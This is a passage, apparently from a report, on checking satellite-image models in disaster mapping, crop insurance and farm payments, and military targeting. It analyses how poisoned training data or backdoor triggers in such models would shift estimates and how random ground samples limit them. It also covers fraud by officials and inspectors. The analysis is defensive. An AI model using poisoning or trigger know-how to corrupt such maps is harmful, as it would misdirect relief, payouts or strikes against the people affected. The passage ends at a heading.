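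If the new building comes from the same population as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The list therefore includes the correct grade at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, though a poor model produces long lists.

Lehmann and colleagues name conformal prediction but didn't test it. Its guarantee depends on the 99 buildings being like the new ones, which a random sample from the current scene would ensure but examples from past disasters would not. HASTE already lets analysts draw and label such a sample to check a map, and the same labels could set the threshold. The guarantee would then apply only to the analyst's reading of the image, and extending it to the actual damage would require a sample checked on the ground.

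### Detecting unfamiliar input

Some methods check for signs that an image is unlike the training data, regardless of the model's reported confidence. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) introduces TARDIS, a detector that works on an already trained model. It compares the activations that familiar images and a batch of new images produce inside the model. It provisionally labels the new images "familiar" if they resemble the familiar ones and "unfamiliar" if they don't. A small classifier trained on these labels can then judge later images.

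In tests on xBD and on EuroSAT, a set of Sentinel-2 land-cover images, the provisional labels were nearly as good as they could be in 13 of 17 set-ups. TARDIS only matched the best earlier detectors, so its main advantage is that nobody has to retrain the model or collect examples of unfamiliar images in advance. But the model doesn't necessarily get unfamiliar images wrong.

Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, tried to predict the failures themselves in maps of burn scars, floods and landslides. They counted a map as a failure if its F-score was below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides, the hardest task. By that standard, the models failed on 33% of the burn-scar images, 21% of the flood images and 53% of the landslide images. SHRUG-FM combines three kinds of warning sign:

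- **The place.** The software compares the location's elevation, land cover and similar features with those of the places in the pretraining data.
- **The embedding.** It measures how far the image's embedding lies from the nearest of 64 typical pretraining embeddings.
- **The answer.** It trains several heads and measures how uncertain they are and how much they disagree.

A decision tree then accepts or rejects each map after at most three checks. An analyst can read the reason for a rejection, such as a steep slope combined with an unusual embedding. Overall, the accepted maps contained fewer failures than those accepted using the model's own uncertainty alone.

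The tree learned which signs are associated with failure from labelled examples in the same datasets as the test images, so it could miss failures produced by a new kind of disaster. The signs based on location can't detect bad weather, because a village's elevation is the same with or without cloud above it.

Distances between embeddings can also help an agency choose a model for a new region before a disaster. In *Predicting out-of-domain performance under geographic distribution shifts*, certain distances between the images or locations of two regions indicated how well a model trained in one region would work in the other, without labels from the new region.

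Lehmann and colleagues consider signals from the embedding more promising than the model's confidence, though they didn't test whether such signals would improve calibration. Their finding about rigid encoders is a reason for caution, since a method based on the embedding can only detect a change in the image if the embedding changes too.

If an agency's map leaves blank the buildings that a detector rejects, readers may take them for undamaged. Around Black River, that would have been most of the buildings. Rejected buildings need their own colour on the map and a place on the list for radar images or a visit.

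## Checking a map against an independent ground sample

Inspecting a building shows what happened to that building. Inspecting a few hundred places can also correct a map's totals for a whole region, if inspectors choose the places at random. Statisticians call the result a design-based estimate because its validity depends on how the sample was drawn, not on whether the model is right. It suits decisions about amounts, such as how much relief money a province needs.

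### Correcting a mapped total

The obvious way to get a flooded area from a map is to count the flooded pixels. But every map contains errors, and false alarms rarely cancel out misses exactly. The standard correction, as Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2013), in *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change*, describe it, starts from the finished map. Inspectors draw random points within each map class and find out what is really there, by a method more accurate than the map. The estimate weights each class's result by its area:

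flooded share = sum over map classes of ( W × p )

Here W is the share of the region that the map puts in a class, and p is the share of the points in that class that turned out to be flooded. With n points in a class, the uncertainty is:

standard error = √( sum over map classes of W² × p × (1 − p) / (n − 1) )

Suppose a map of 1,000,000 hectares marks 10% as flooded. Inspectors check 300 points there and find 240 flooded. They check 700 points in the rest and find 14 flooded. The flooded share is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098, or 98,000 hectares. The standard error is:

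√( 0.01 × 0.16 / 299 + 0.81 × 0.0196 / 699 ) = 0.0053

Multiplying the standard error of 5,300 hectares by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 10,400 hectares, so the 95% confidence interval is 98,000 ± 10,400 hectares. If someone repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true area.

The corrected total is close to the mapped 100,000 hectares only because two large errors nearly cancel out. The map wrongly marks about 20,000 hectares as flooded and misses about 18,000 flooded hectares.

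The map makes the estimate more precise, even though the inspectors determine what is actually on the ground. Without the map, 1,000 random points would give a margin of error of about 18,400 hectares, and the office would need roughly 3,150 points to reduce it to 10,400.

Rare classes need more sample points than their share of the map's area would give them. Olofsson and colleagues use a hypothetical forest map in which deforestation covers 2% of the area. Proportional allocation would give deforestation about 13 of the 641 sample points, so they give it 75. The map's overall accuracy is 95%, but it misses about a quarter of the deforestation. It shows 18,000 hectares of deforestation, while the corrected estimate is 21,158 hectares, plus or minus 6,158.

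### What a poisoned map does to the estimate

The inspectors' findings determine the estimated total area, and the map serves only to group the points. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) states that "the actual map values do not impact the area estimates".

Suppose an attacker has poisoned the flood model's training data, and the map now marks only 40,000 hectares as flooded. Four fifths of that area really is flooded, but the map marks another 66,000 flooded hectares as dry. A typical sample of the same size would have 240 flooded points out of 300 in the area marked flooded and 48 out of 700 in the area marked dry. The corrected estimate is then 97,800 hectares, give or take 18,100. The pixel count is too low by more than half, while the corrected estimate is still close to the true 98,000 hectares,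 though with a wider interval.

This protection holds only if every place has some chance of selection and the office knows that chance for each place it selects. The map must also be final before anyone draws the sample. If the developers saw the results and corrected the map at those points, the points would no longer represent the rest of the map.

A corrected total also doesn't show which villages the map got wrong. To estimate the flooded share of a single village to within 10 percentage points, the office would need about 100 points in that village. Visits take days, so the sample can correct the relief budget but comes too late to help decide where the first boats go.

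### Prediction-powered inference

Many decisions concern an average or a trend instead of an area. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI), which applies the same idea to almost any statistic. For an average, the formula is:

estimate = average prediction everywhere + average of (truth − prediction) at the sampled places

Suppose a satellite map puts the average maize yield of a region at 6.0 tonnes per hectare. At 100 randomly chosen fields, the map's average is 6.2 tonnes and the measured average is 5.5. Subtracting the 0.7-tonne difference from the map's regional average gives a corrected estimate of 5.3 tonnes per hectare.

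*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that this formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. The older literature explains that the estimate's uncertainty depends on how much the map's errors vary, not on how much the yields vary. If measured yields have a standard deviation of 1.5 tonnes and the map's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 tonnes, the 100 fields plus the map give an estimate as precise as 625 fields would without the map.

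A badly poisoned map could have errors that vary more than the yields do, which would make using it worse than ignoring it. Wang and Kluger's *Prediction-Powered Inference for Agricultural Decision-Making* therefore recommends multiplying the map's contribution by a factor that the software chooses to minimize uncertainty. If the map is useless, the factor falls towards zero and the office's estimate relies almost entirely on its survey.

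*Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (Lu, Kluger and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) used prediction-powered inference (PPI) to measure how American forest cover changes with elevation. It combined 67,968 points from a satellite-based map with 500 points of known forest cover. The map alone understated the relationship, and its narrow confidence interval missed the true value. The PPI interval contained the true value and was narrower than the interval from the 500 points alone. In the paper's best case, adding the map improved precision as much as having 17 times as many checked points would have.

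Later work has refined the correction, though the gains are sometimes modest. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) describes a version that uses a decision tree, so different kinds of places can get different corrections. With 800 labelled points, its interval for the Amazon's average deforestation rate was 9.0% narrower than that of PPI++, an improved form of the original method. *Scalable Vision-Guided Crop Yield Estimation* (Li, Irgau and colleagues, 2026), a study meant for insurers, combined cheap field photographs with crop cuts, in which staff harvest and weigh a small plot. Adding the photographs was equivalent to taking 12% to 23% more crop cuts for maize and up to 73% more for rice, even in zones with as few as 20 fields.

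Applying one correction to a whole country can bias comparisons between its regions. Mozer shows that this bias equals the difference between the groups' average errors, and that a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Gordon, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Estimates of Global Forest Cover*, sampled sites across Africa and found that widely used satellite products underestimate deforestation most in the places that have the most of it. A single correction for the continent would therefore still understate deforestation in the worst-hit districts. An attacker who poisoned one district's labels would benefit in the same way, so an office that pays by district needs a ground sample in each one.

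### Fields that are easy to reach

Most existing ground data don't come from a random draw. Field teams drive along roads, label what they can see, and skip small or remote plots. Zaytar and a team mostly from Microsoft measured the effect in five European regions where farmers' subsidy declarations give a label for every parcel. In *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), they simulated six common collection habits, each with 1,000 labels. They then compared a crop map's score on those labels with its score on the whole region. (The score was macro-F1, the average of the F-scores for the classes.)

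The score on the collected labels was too high by up to 0.20, with the largest error caused by skipping small parcels. Labelling near roads had almost no effect in these regions. Testing on separate 5-kilometre blocks, a common precaution, still overstated the score by up to 0.18 because the blocks over-represented the same kinds of parcel.

The repair is to give more weight to labels from neglected kinds of place. Software estimates the probability q that a point with given features belongs to the labelled set and not to a random sample of the region, then gives each label this weight:

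weight = (1 − q) / q

A label from a rarely visited kind of field (q = 0.1) gets a weight of 9, and one from an often visited kind (q = 0.9) gets 0.11. Used with PPI, these weights cut the largest average error from 0.18 to 0.07. The nominal 95% intervals were still too narrow and contained the true score in 89% of runs. Zaytar and colleagues chose regions where they expected large gaps, so the 0.20 gap is near the upper end. Their ground truth also comes from declarations by farmers who are paid according to what they declare.

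The same weighting method gave an unstable result in Kenya. A crop map trained on labels from helmet-mounted cameras scored 0.93 in an ordinary test and 0.61 after weighting, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.82. Trees cover 44% of the region but hardly appear in the roadside labels. The few labels from undersampled kinds of place received nearly all the weight, so the 2,478 labels gave about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones. Weighting can't correct for kinds of place that nobody visited.

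Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, gives the theoretical reason to prefer a probability sample. If the office knows each place's probability of selection, the correction is unbiased even when the map's errors cluster in space, as they usually do. Without those probabilities, the corrected estimate can still contain an error that the confidence interval doesn't account for.

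Even when the sample is drawn properly, closed roads can keep inspectors from reaching some points. Suppose inspectors in the flood example couldn't reach 70 of the 700 points in the area marked dry, and found all 14 flooded points among the other 630. The estimated total flooded area would be 98,000 hectares if all the unreached points were dry, and 188,000 if all were flooded. Unreached points are more likely than others to be flooded, so the office should report them rather than quietly replace them with points that are easier to reach.

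### How good is the truth?

The formulas treat the inspectors' findings as correct. But in studies that Tyukavina and colleagues cite, people labelling the same places from images often disagreed, in one case on about 30% of them.

Small labeling errors matter most when the class is rare. If inspectors in the flood example mislabel 2% of all points at random, they will call about 2% of the dry land flooded. Because most of the land is dry, this raises the expected estimate from 98,000 to 114,000 hectares, with a margin of 13,800, so the interval no longer contains the true area. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. In a simulation that Tyukavina and colleagues describe, 100 sites with 99% correct labels gave a better estimate of a map's accuracy than 10,000 sites with 95% correct labels.

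Visiting every point is expensive, so many offices have people identify what is there from satellite images. Both sets of guidelines allow this, even with the same images that the model used, if these identifications are more accurate than the map. Tyukavina and colleagues add that the people examining the images shouldn't know what the map shows at each point.

Having a person label the sample points from images is a reasonable check on a poisoned or backdoored model, because a pattern that misleads a network usually has no effect on a person. It doesn't protect against a forged image or a convincing decoy, since the person and the model are both working from the same false scene. Where forgery is a serious possibility, someone has to visit the points or use images from another operator.

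A map also looks more accurate than it is when the reference labels share its errors. In another simulation, researchers created reference labels that shared half of their errors with one of several maps. The test ranked that map as the most accurate every time, although its true accuracy was up to 13 percentage points below that of the best map.

### Inspectors who can be bribed

Bribing one inspector is surely easier than poisoning a training set, and unlike honest mistakes, a bribed inspector's false reports all shift the estimate in the same direction. Each of the 700 points in the area marked dry stands for about 1,286 hectares, so ten false reports of flooding there would add about 12,900 hectares to the estimated flooded area, more than the margin of error.

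Even with ten false reports of flooding, inspectors would have listed only 24 flooded points in the area marked dry, so a second team could check for false reports by revisiting all 24. To hide a flood, someone would instead report flooded points as dry, and the second team would have to recheck a random share of the dry reports to notice. If ten of the 700 reports are false and the team rechecks 100, it has about a 21% chance of missing all ten.

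Keeping the sample points secret also helps, because a landowner who learns in advance which points the inspectors will visit needs to prepare only those. The office can draw the points after the map is final and tell each inspector only on the day of the visit. It can also use a public lottery result as the starting number for the random draw, so that nobody can redraw until a convenient sample comes up. It also helps if the map's maker has no part in the checking.

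### Twenty fields in 100,000

A sample that protects the total can miss a small, targeted fraud. Suppose an insurer's model covers 100,000 fields, and 20 of them carry a trigger that makes the model report a failed crop. Inspectors who visit 1,000 random fields have a 99% chance of missing any given one, so the chance that they miss all 20 is:

0.99²⁰ = 0.82

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to visit about 13,900 fields.

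Finding a triggered field may not help much. If the model is wrong about 5% of fields, the 1,000 visits will turn up about 50 ordinary errors, and the triggered field will look like another. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to notice something the triggered fields have in common, such as an owner or an odd object on the ground.

The estimate of the total is still right, since 20 fields are 0.02% of the region. But the insurer pays by the field. Spending the same 1,000 visits differently improves the odds a great deal:

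| Where the 1,000 visits go | Chance of missing all 20 | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Random fields | 82% | Nothing about the attacker |
| Fields drawn in proportion to their insured value | 14% | Each triggered field is worth ten times a typical one |
| 700 of the 5,000 fields with a payout, 300 of the others | 5% | The attacker wants payouts |
| Every payout that a second sensor's map disputes | Almost zero | The trigger doesn't affect the second map, which disputes one payout in five |

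The first three plans are probability samples, so the insurer can also use them to correct its totals if it weights each field by its chance of selection. Sending 300 inspectors to fields without a payout keeps every field's chance above zero, and it is the only part of the third plan that could catch the insurer's own staff suppressing valid claims. There are usually few enough sensitive sites, such as hospitals after an earthquake, to check every one.

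If inspectors visit after the insurer pays, honest claims aren't delayed, and the prospect of a visit may still deter fraud. Suppose a false claim brings a farmer €2,000. If the chance of a visit is 1%, the farmer expects to profit unless getting caught costs more than €198,000. At 14%, the inspection rate for paid fields in the third plan, that threshold falls to about €12,300. Checking afterwards works for payments because an insurer can reclaim them, but it can't undo the bombing of the wrong building. The evidence also has to last until the visit, and a farmer can destroy it in a day by ploughing the field.

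A second sensor doesn't have this problem, because radar images from the day of the claim remain in the archive. But the two maps would often disagree for ordinary reasons. If they disagreed at the 18% rate of the flood office's optical and radar maps, they would differ on about 18,000 of the 100,000 fields. Inspectors could visit only a small part of those, and 1,000 random visits would miss all 20 triggered fields about a third of the time. The second map is much more useful when the insurer first narrows the list to fields with payouts. Inspectors can then visit fields on that list to find out which map is right.

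## Satellite-based crop insurance and farm payments

Revisiting individual fields, or checking them against radar, helps an insurer that pays by the field. But many of the largest schemes that use satellite data pay every farmer in an area according to one number, so an error in that number can deprive thousands of people of a payout.

### Paying on an index

Ordinary crop insurance pays after an inspector has seen the damaged field, while index insurance pays according to a measure such as rainfall or a village's average yield, without inspecting individual losses. Index insurance is cheap to run where farms are small, can pay quickly, and is hard for one farmer to cheat. In a village with 500 hectares of soybean, a farmer who made a 2-hectare field look completely barren would lower the village average by only 0.4%.

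The drawback is basis risk, the gap between what the index pays and what the farmer lost. If a scheme pays when a village's average yield falls below 3.0 tonnes per hectare, a farmer whose field yields 1.5 tonnes after a hailstorm gets nothing if the village still averages 3.0. Averaging causes this part of basis risk, which would remain even if the index measured the village average perfectly. The index can also misestimate that average.

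### The wrong maize in Malawi

In 2015 Malawi's government bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union initiative. ARC's model, Africa RiskView, compares satellite-based rainfall estimates with the water a crop needs as it grows. The premium was $4.7 million according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*, and $5 million according to ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience*.

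Drought followed, and the government declared a national emergency in April 2016. According to ActionAid, 6.7 million people were short of food. The model indicated that no payout was due. The insurance news site Artemis reports that the government disputed this and asked for a reassessment.

According to African Risk Capacity (ARC), the reassessment showed that many farmers had switched to maize that ripens in 90 days, while the model assumed varieties that take 120 to 140 days. Maize that ripens sooner also flowers sooner, so the same dry spell can ruin one variety and spare another. The 2015/16 rains were particularly bad for the faster-ripening maize. When ARC corrected the assumption, the model triggered a payout.

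Finance minister Goodall Gondwe announced a payout of about $8.1 million on 16 November 2016 (EnviroNews Nigeria, 2016). He had earlier put it at about $4 million, according to The Nation's *Malawi to get K3 billion from insurer*. The payout was about $1.20 for each person short of food. The announcement came seven months after the declaration of emergency, and ARC still had to approve the government's spending plan before releasing the money.

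The error came from an outdated assumption about what farmers were growing. Nobody had tampered with anything, and even perfect rainfall data would not have prevented it. GFDRR (2017), a technical note from a World Bank disaster-risk facility, later examined how much the model's results change when its inputs change, using maize in Malawi as one of its cases. That kind of test is most useful before anyone signs a policy.

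ARC's correction was well founded, but ARC changed the model after the season, under political pressure, and the new version gave the result its customer wanted. An insurer that can do this can also make a worse change or refuse a good one. The contract would be safer if it specified in advance what evidence reopens a result and who examines it.

### India's formula

India's national crop insurance scheme, Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY), has insured more than 924 million farmer applications and paid over ₹2.06 trillion in claims since 2016, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2026).

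The insurance unit for major crops is usually a village or village council area. Field staff estimate its yield from crop cuts, officially called crop-cutting experiments, in a few chosen fields. The Ministry of Agriculture & Farmers Welfare's *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY) Operational Guidelines* (2023) require at least four per crop in each village and give this formula:

payout = (threshold yield − actual yield) / threshold yield × sum insured

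The threshold is the average yield of the best five of the past seven years, multiplied by an indemnity level of 70%, 80% or 90%. If the best five wheat harvests average 3,760 kilograms per hectare, the threshold at 90% is 3,384 kilograms per hectare.

In 2023 the government added the Yield Estimation System based on Technology, or YES-TECH, which estimates yields from satellite, weather and field data. A state can choose among five approaches, including machine learning and "semi-physical" models, which calculate how much sunlight a crop absorbs and turns into grain. The actual yield becomes a blend, where w is the weight of the model:

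actual yield = (1 − w) × crop-cutting yield + w × modelled yield

Suppose the threshold is 3.0 tonnes per hectare, the crop cuts give 2.4 and the model gives 3.0. With a 30% weight on the model, the blended yield is 0.7 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 3.0 = 2.58 tonnes. The payout falls from 20% to 14% of the sum insured.

The 30% is a minimum that states may exceed. The weights in the table come from *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh* (Mahaur and Khurana, 2026), a field study for the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi.

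| Weight of the model | Where | Blended yield (tonnes per hectare) | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before YES-TECH | 2.40 | 20% |
| 30% | Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka, Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu, among others | 2.58 | 14% |
| 40% | Haryana, Maharashtra, Uttar Pradesh | 2.64 | 12% |
| 100% | Madhya Pradesh | 3.00 | 0% |

*GeoSpatial Technology for Crop yield Estimation (YES-TECH)* (2026), from Haryana's space agency, HSAC, gives the weight of the modelled yield in the state as 30%. The Ministry of Agriculture & Farmers' Welfare's *Advisory to the States/UTs & Insurance Companies on Implementation of PMFBY* (2026) keeps the 2023 rules in force for the 2026–27 seasons. These rules raise the weight to as much as 50% in districts where staff record few crop cuts through an approved app. If a state misses the deadline for its crop-cutting data, the modelled yield replaces the crop cuts entirely.

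When the model's yield estimate is exactly at the threshold, giving the model a 30% weight reduces the payout by 30%. The reduction is the same whether the crop cuts were genuine, in which case farmers lose money they were owed, or falsified, in which case it prevents part of a fraud.

### How good the modelled yield is

Insurers' remote-sensing teams told Mahaur and Khurana that the estimates can be off by 20% to 30%, so the model's 25% overestimate in the worked case would not be unusual.

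Crop cuts are imprecise too, because four plots are a very small sample. If yields within a village have a standard deviation of 0.6 tonnes, the average of four random plots has a standard error of 0.3. Suppose the model's typical error is 0.6 tonnes, or 25% of 2.4. If the two errors are unrelated and neither method leans high or low, giving the model a 30% weight produces a standard error of 0.28, slightly better than crop cuts alone. At 40% the standard error is 0.30, the same as crop cuts alone, and at 100% it is 0.60, twice as large. On these assumptions a 30% weight is reasonable, and a 100% weight makes sense only if the crop cuts are badly corrupted.

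Random errors also don't cancel out in the payouts, because a payout can't fall below zero. Suppose a village's true yield is exactly at the threshold and the payout depends only on the model's estimate. If the estimate is equally likely to be 25% too high or 25% too low, the insurance pays nothing half the time and 25% of the sum insured the other half. On average, it pays 12.5% of the sum insured for a loss that didn't happen.

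Bad harvests are probably harder to model than normal ones. The Mahalanobis National Crop Forecast Centre's manual, *Yield Estimation System Based on Technology (YES-TECH) under PMFBY* (2023), tells states to include both low and high yields in the training data. A model trained on few failed harvests will tend to predict yields closer to normal, which understates losses in the years when farmers need the insurance most.

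Satellite images also don't show some crop losses. Farmers and a local agricultural officer in Madhya Pradesh described soybean that looked green and ready to harvest but had empty pods. A yield estimate based on leaf greenness would miss this loss.

The manual also allows some error in the crop map used to select pixels for the model. The map may miss up to 20% of a crop's area, but other crops must make up less than 10% of the mapped area. The stricter limit on wrong crops is sensible because a missing field does little harm to a village average if the remaining fields are typical, while a field of the wrong crop distorts it.

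Madhya Pradesh had almost 131,000 geotagged ground points in August 2025, but they don't replace the independent ground sample described in the previous section. Field agents there note attributes such as crop height, foliage and soil moisture, but don't weigh the harvest. District officials said the visits were sometimes a formality to meet targets.

### False harvests in the training data

Mahaur and Khurana interviewed about 50 farmers in 13 villages, along with officials and insurers. Small farmers, district officials and insurers all said that influential soybean growers had obtained large payouts by getting local staff to record low yields. Small farmers, unlike insurers, have no interest in this explanation, which makes it more credible, but it is still testimony unsupported by an audit. Officials also described farmers overstating their yields to collect more from Bhavantar, a state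 scheme that compensates farmers for low market prices.

This kind of fraud is easy with four plots per village. If all four really yield 3.0 tonnes and one official writes down 1.5 for one of them, the average falls to 2.63 and everyone insured for that crop in the village gets a payout of 12.5%. The single farmer with 2 hectares could change the satellite estimate far less.

Repeated false reports eventually hurt the farmers who benefited from them, because the reports lower the threshold. If a village really harvests 1,000 kilograms per hectare every year and the indemnity level is 90%, the correct threshold is 900. Two years of false reports at 600 change nothing, because the formula drops the two worst years. After five such years in seven, the threshold is 684. If the harvest then really falls to 700, the village gets nothing, although accurate reports would have brought it 22% of the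 sum insured.

Insurers told Mahaur and Khurana that this explains the recent fall in claims. State officials added that the machine-learning models were trained on the same historical crop cuts and reproduced their errors. This was in effect training-data poisoning, although the people responsible wanted payouts and probably never thought about a model.

The two explanations partly contradict each other. If every past yield was recorded at 80% of its true value, the threshold is 20% too low. A model that learned perfectly from those records also reports 80% of the true yield, so the two errors cancel:

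(0.8 × threshold − 0.8 × actual) / (0.8 × threshold) = (threshold − actual) / threshold

Farmers lose out only if the model is more accurate than the old records. This is plausible, since false reports were probably concentrated in certain villages and years, while the model was trained on data from the whole state. The semi-physical models used for winter crops don't depend on historical yields. But Mahaur and Khurana's conclusion that old false reports are the main cause is based on interviews and a worked illustration. Supervised crop cuts in a random sample of villages would test this.

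Officials expect the threshold to correct itself as model-based yields accumulate, although the manual says that modelled outputs are not meant to change threshold values. If model-based yields do enter the threshold in Madhya Pradesh, the threshold and the current yield will both come from models. A constant error would cancel out, but a loss that the models can't detect, such as empty pods, would not appear in either. Mahaur and Khurana recommend that other states move gradually towards a 100% weight, but the evidence they collected doesn't support a 100% weight unless some crop cuts are kept as a check.

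### Protests and falling claims

India's government told Parliament that nobody had reported a dispute over YES-TECH in the 2023 monsoon season. In 2024–25, farmers and unions in several districts of Madhya Pradesh protested that payouts were too low. *Beyond the lens* (Mahaur and Khurana, 2026) describes a farmer in Sehore district, Makhan Singh Mewada, who lost more than a third of a soybean crop to rain and animals in 2025. A year after submitting a claim, Mewada had received no payment and no word about it.

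Between 2018 and 2024, monsoon-season claims in Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha districts fell from ₹2.18 billion to ₹552 million, and winter-season claims fell from ₹1.1 billion to ₹93 million. The model can't account for the whole fall. State officials say crop losses were also smaller in recent years. Claims depend on the weather, so comparing two years gives little information about the years between them.

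Many wheat and paddy growers, however, were pleased that payments now arrived on time, and paddy farmers in Jabalpur district received payouts after several years without any. The 2026 monsoon season is a harder test. Business Standard's *Crop insurance claims set for multi-year high as weather losses mount* (2026) reports that insurers expect the season's claims to exceed premiums after dry spells and cyclones.

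In one complaint, district officials cited two farmers with adjacent fields of the same size who received ₹40,000 and ₹60,000. This may have more to do with the insurance than with the satellites, because under an area scheme a village boundary between the fields could produce such a gap even if every yield estimate were correct.

### Europe's farm payments

The European Union mostly pays farmers by the hectare, not for losses. Each year, farmers draw their parcels on a digital map and declare what they grow. Since 2023, every member country has had to run an Area Monitoring System, which uses Sentinel satellite images to check whether the activity on each parcel matches the declaration.

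The crop classifiers in such systems commonly learn from the declarations themselves, since no other source labels so many parcels. They can still catch false declarations if these are rare. Suppose a region has 20,000 honestly declared maize parcels and 100 more that farmers declared as a protein crop with a higher payment. Only about 0.5% of the parcels that look like maize have the false label, so the classifier still classifies them all as maize and flags the 100 whose declarations don't match.

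Training a classifier on farmers' declarations fails when most declarations for a certain kind of land are false. For example, people declare abandoned hillsides only to claim payments, so the only labelled examples may be hillsides falsely declared as grazed pasture. The classifier would then learn to identify abandoned hillsides as pasture. Labels from parcels that inspectors chose and visited would prevent this.

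A fraud case in Greece shows another limit. In October 2025 the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, announced 37 arrests over subsidies paid by OPEKEPE, the Greek farm payments agency. It alleged that since at least 2018 people had claimed money for pasture that wasn't theirs or didn't qualify, and had inflated their livestock numbers. It estimated the damage at more than €19.6 million. Earlier that year the European Commission had imposed a penalty of about €392 million on Greece for years of weak controls.

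Satellite monitoring could have checked only one of these allegedly false claims, that the land qualified as pasture. It can't show who owns or leases a hillside, and sheep are too small to detect in images with 10-metre pixels, so those claims have to be checked against land registers, leases and animal records. Many of the allegedly false claims also date from before monitoring became compulsory, and no public evidence shows that satellites exposed the scheme.

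### No known attack on a live scheme

There is no documented case of anyone using altered pixels, a backdoor or data poisoning against the model of a working crop insurance or farm payment scheme. Experiments are scarce too. The 2023 survey by Mei and colleagues mostly covers attacks on scene classification and object detection. Yield estimation is a regression task, in which the model outputs a number rather than a label, and the regression attacks in the survey concern models used in drones. Of the experiments described earlier, the closest is the work on adversarial training for hyperspectral images. One of its four scenes, Salinas, shows Californian vegetable fields, so it does test crop-type classification, but in a setting very different from a national payment system.

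A yield model would be awkward for an outside attacker to manipulate because the images come from public archives, the model combines them with weather and soil data, and the result is averaged over a whole village. People who legitimately supply or handle the data can manipulate the result much more easily. An official can record a false harvest, and a contractor can change the crop map or the file of past yields.

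Insurers can also influence yield estimates legitimately. In Madhya Pradesh, they run their own yield models. When estimates differ, the state's technical contractor, a public science council, takes the insurers' results into account after discussions. Farmers have no comparable way to submit an estimate.

### Appeals and field re-checks

Under India's rules, an insurer has 7 days to object to the yield data, and the state department has another 7 to settle the objection. The dispute can then go to a state technical committee and, under certain conditions, to a central one. One condition is that the insurer's and the state's estimates differ by more than 25%. Estimates of 2.4 and 3.0 tonnes differ by exactly 25%, so they would not meet this condition.

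In the final stage, a technical agency compares the recorded yields with satellite and weather data. If a village's crop cuts are clearly inconsistent with that data, the agency combines the crop-cut yield with a modelled yield, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller error. This works well for finding false crop cuts but poorly for finding model errors, because the agency may use the same kind of model.

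Farmers have a separate grievance route through district and state committees and a helpline, but they can't easily use it well if they don't know how the state calculated their payout. District officials said they often didn't know either. In the state-run review, the mentoring institute that helps the contractor improve its results also approves them. An appeal would be stronger if an institute that had no part in producing the estimate examined it.

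From the 2026 monsoon season, farmers can claim individually for damage by wild animals and for flooded paddy, according to The Statesman's *Relief for farmers*. They have 72 hours to upload geotagged photographs. Individual claims reduce basis risk for losses that a village average does not reflect, but the insurer has to check whether the photographs are genuine. European farmers whose parcels are flagged can also send geotagged photographs or correct their declaration, and an inspector can visit if doubt remains.

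A yield dispute is harder to settle with a visit, because an inspector can't measure a field's yield after the harvest, so any re-check has to happen while the crop is still standing. A state could compare the model's estimate with farmers' photographs a few weeks before harvest and send a second crop-cutting team to villages where the two don't match. It could also publish the threshold, the crop-cutting yield, the modelled yield and the weight given to each yield for every village, so that any farmer can recalculate the payout.

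## Satellite image models in military intelligence and targeting

Unlike a wrong crop insurance payout, a missile strike cannot be reversed, so a military has to find errors in its target information before it fires. The best-documented case is the United States, whose forces used image-reading software on a very large scale in the 2026 war against Iran.

### From an image to a proposed target

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) supplies and analyses satellite images for the armed forces. It also runs detection models that came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Military staff view and work with those detections in the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir.

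1. A detection model goes through a satellite or drone image and marks each object it recognises with a box, a label and a confidence score.
2. The Maven Smart System puts the detections on one map together with radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence.
3. The software proposes points of interest, and an officer accepts or dismisses each one.
4. For an accepted point, staff check what the place is and whether they may lawfully attack it. A military lawyer reviews the result and a commander decides.
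5. The software also suggests which unit should strike and with what weapon.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief described the second and fifth steps at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Some accounts of the war combine the third and fourth steps and treat a proposed point as a chosen target.

In May 2025 NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, said the agency used AI to sift through millions of detections a day. Maven had over 20,000 active users by then, four times as many as in March 2024, according to MeriTalk (2025). Palantir's contract allowed for up to $1.3 billion of spending by 2029. Army leaders wanted units to be able to choose or dismiss a thousand targets an hour, which would give each person 72 seconds per target if 20 people shared the work.

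By September 2026, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped their forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

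Public figures on detection accuracy are older. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, and under 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts identified 84%. Today's models are probably better. Air Force Times, which cites these figures, also quotes a Ukrainian drone developer, Matviyuk, who says automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because crews camouflage them. Matviyuk's drones fly much closer to their targets than any satellite, so camouflage is a problem even when an object fills many pixels.

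### The school in Minab

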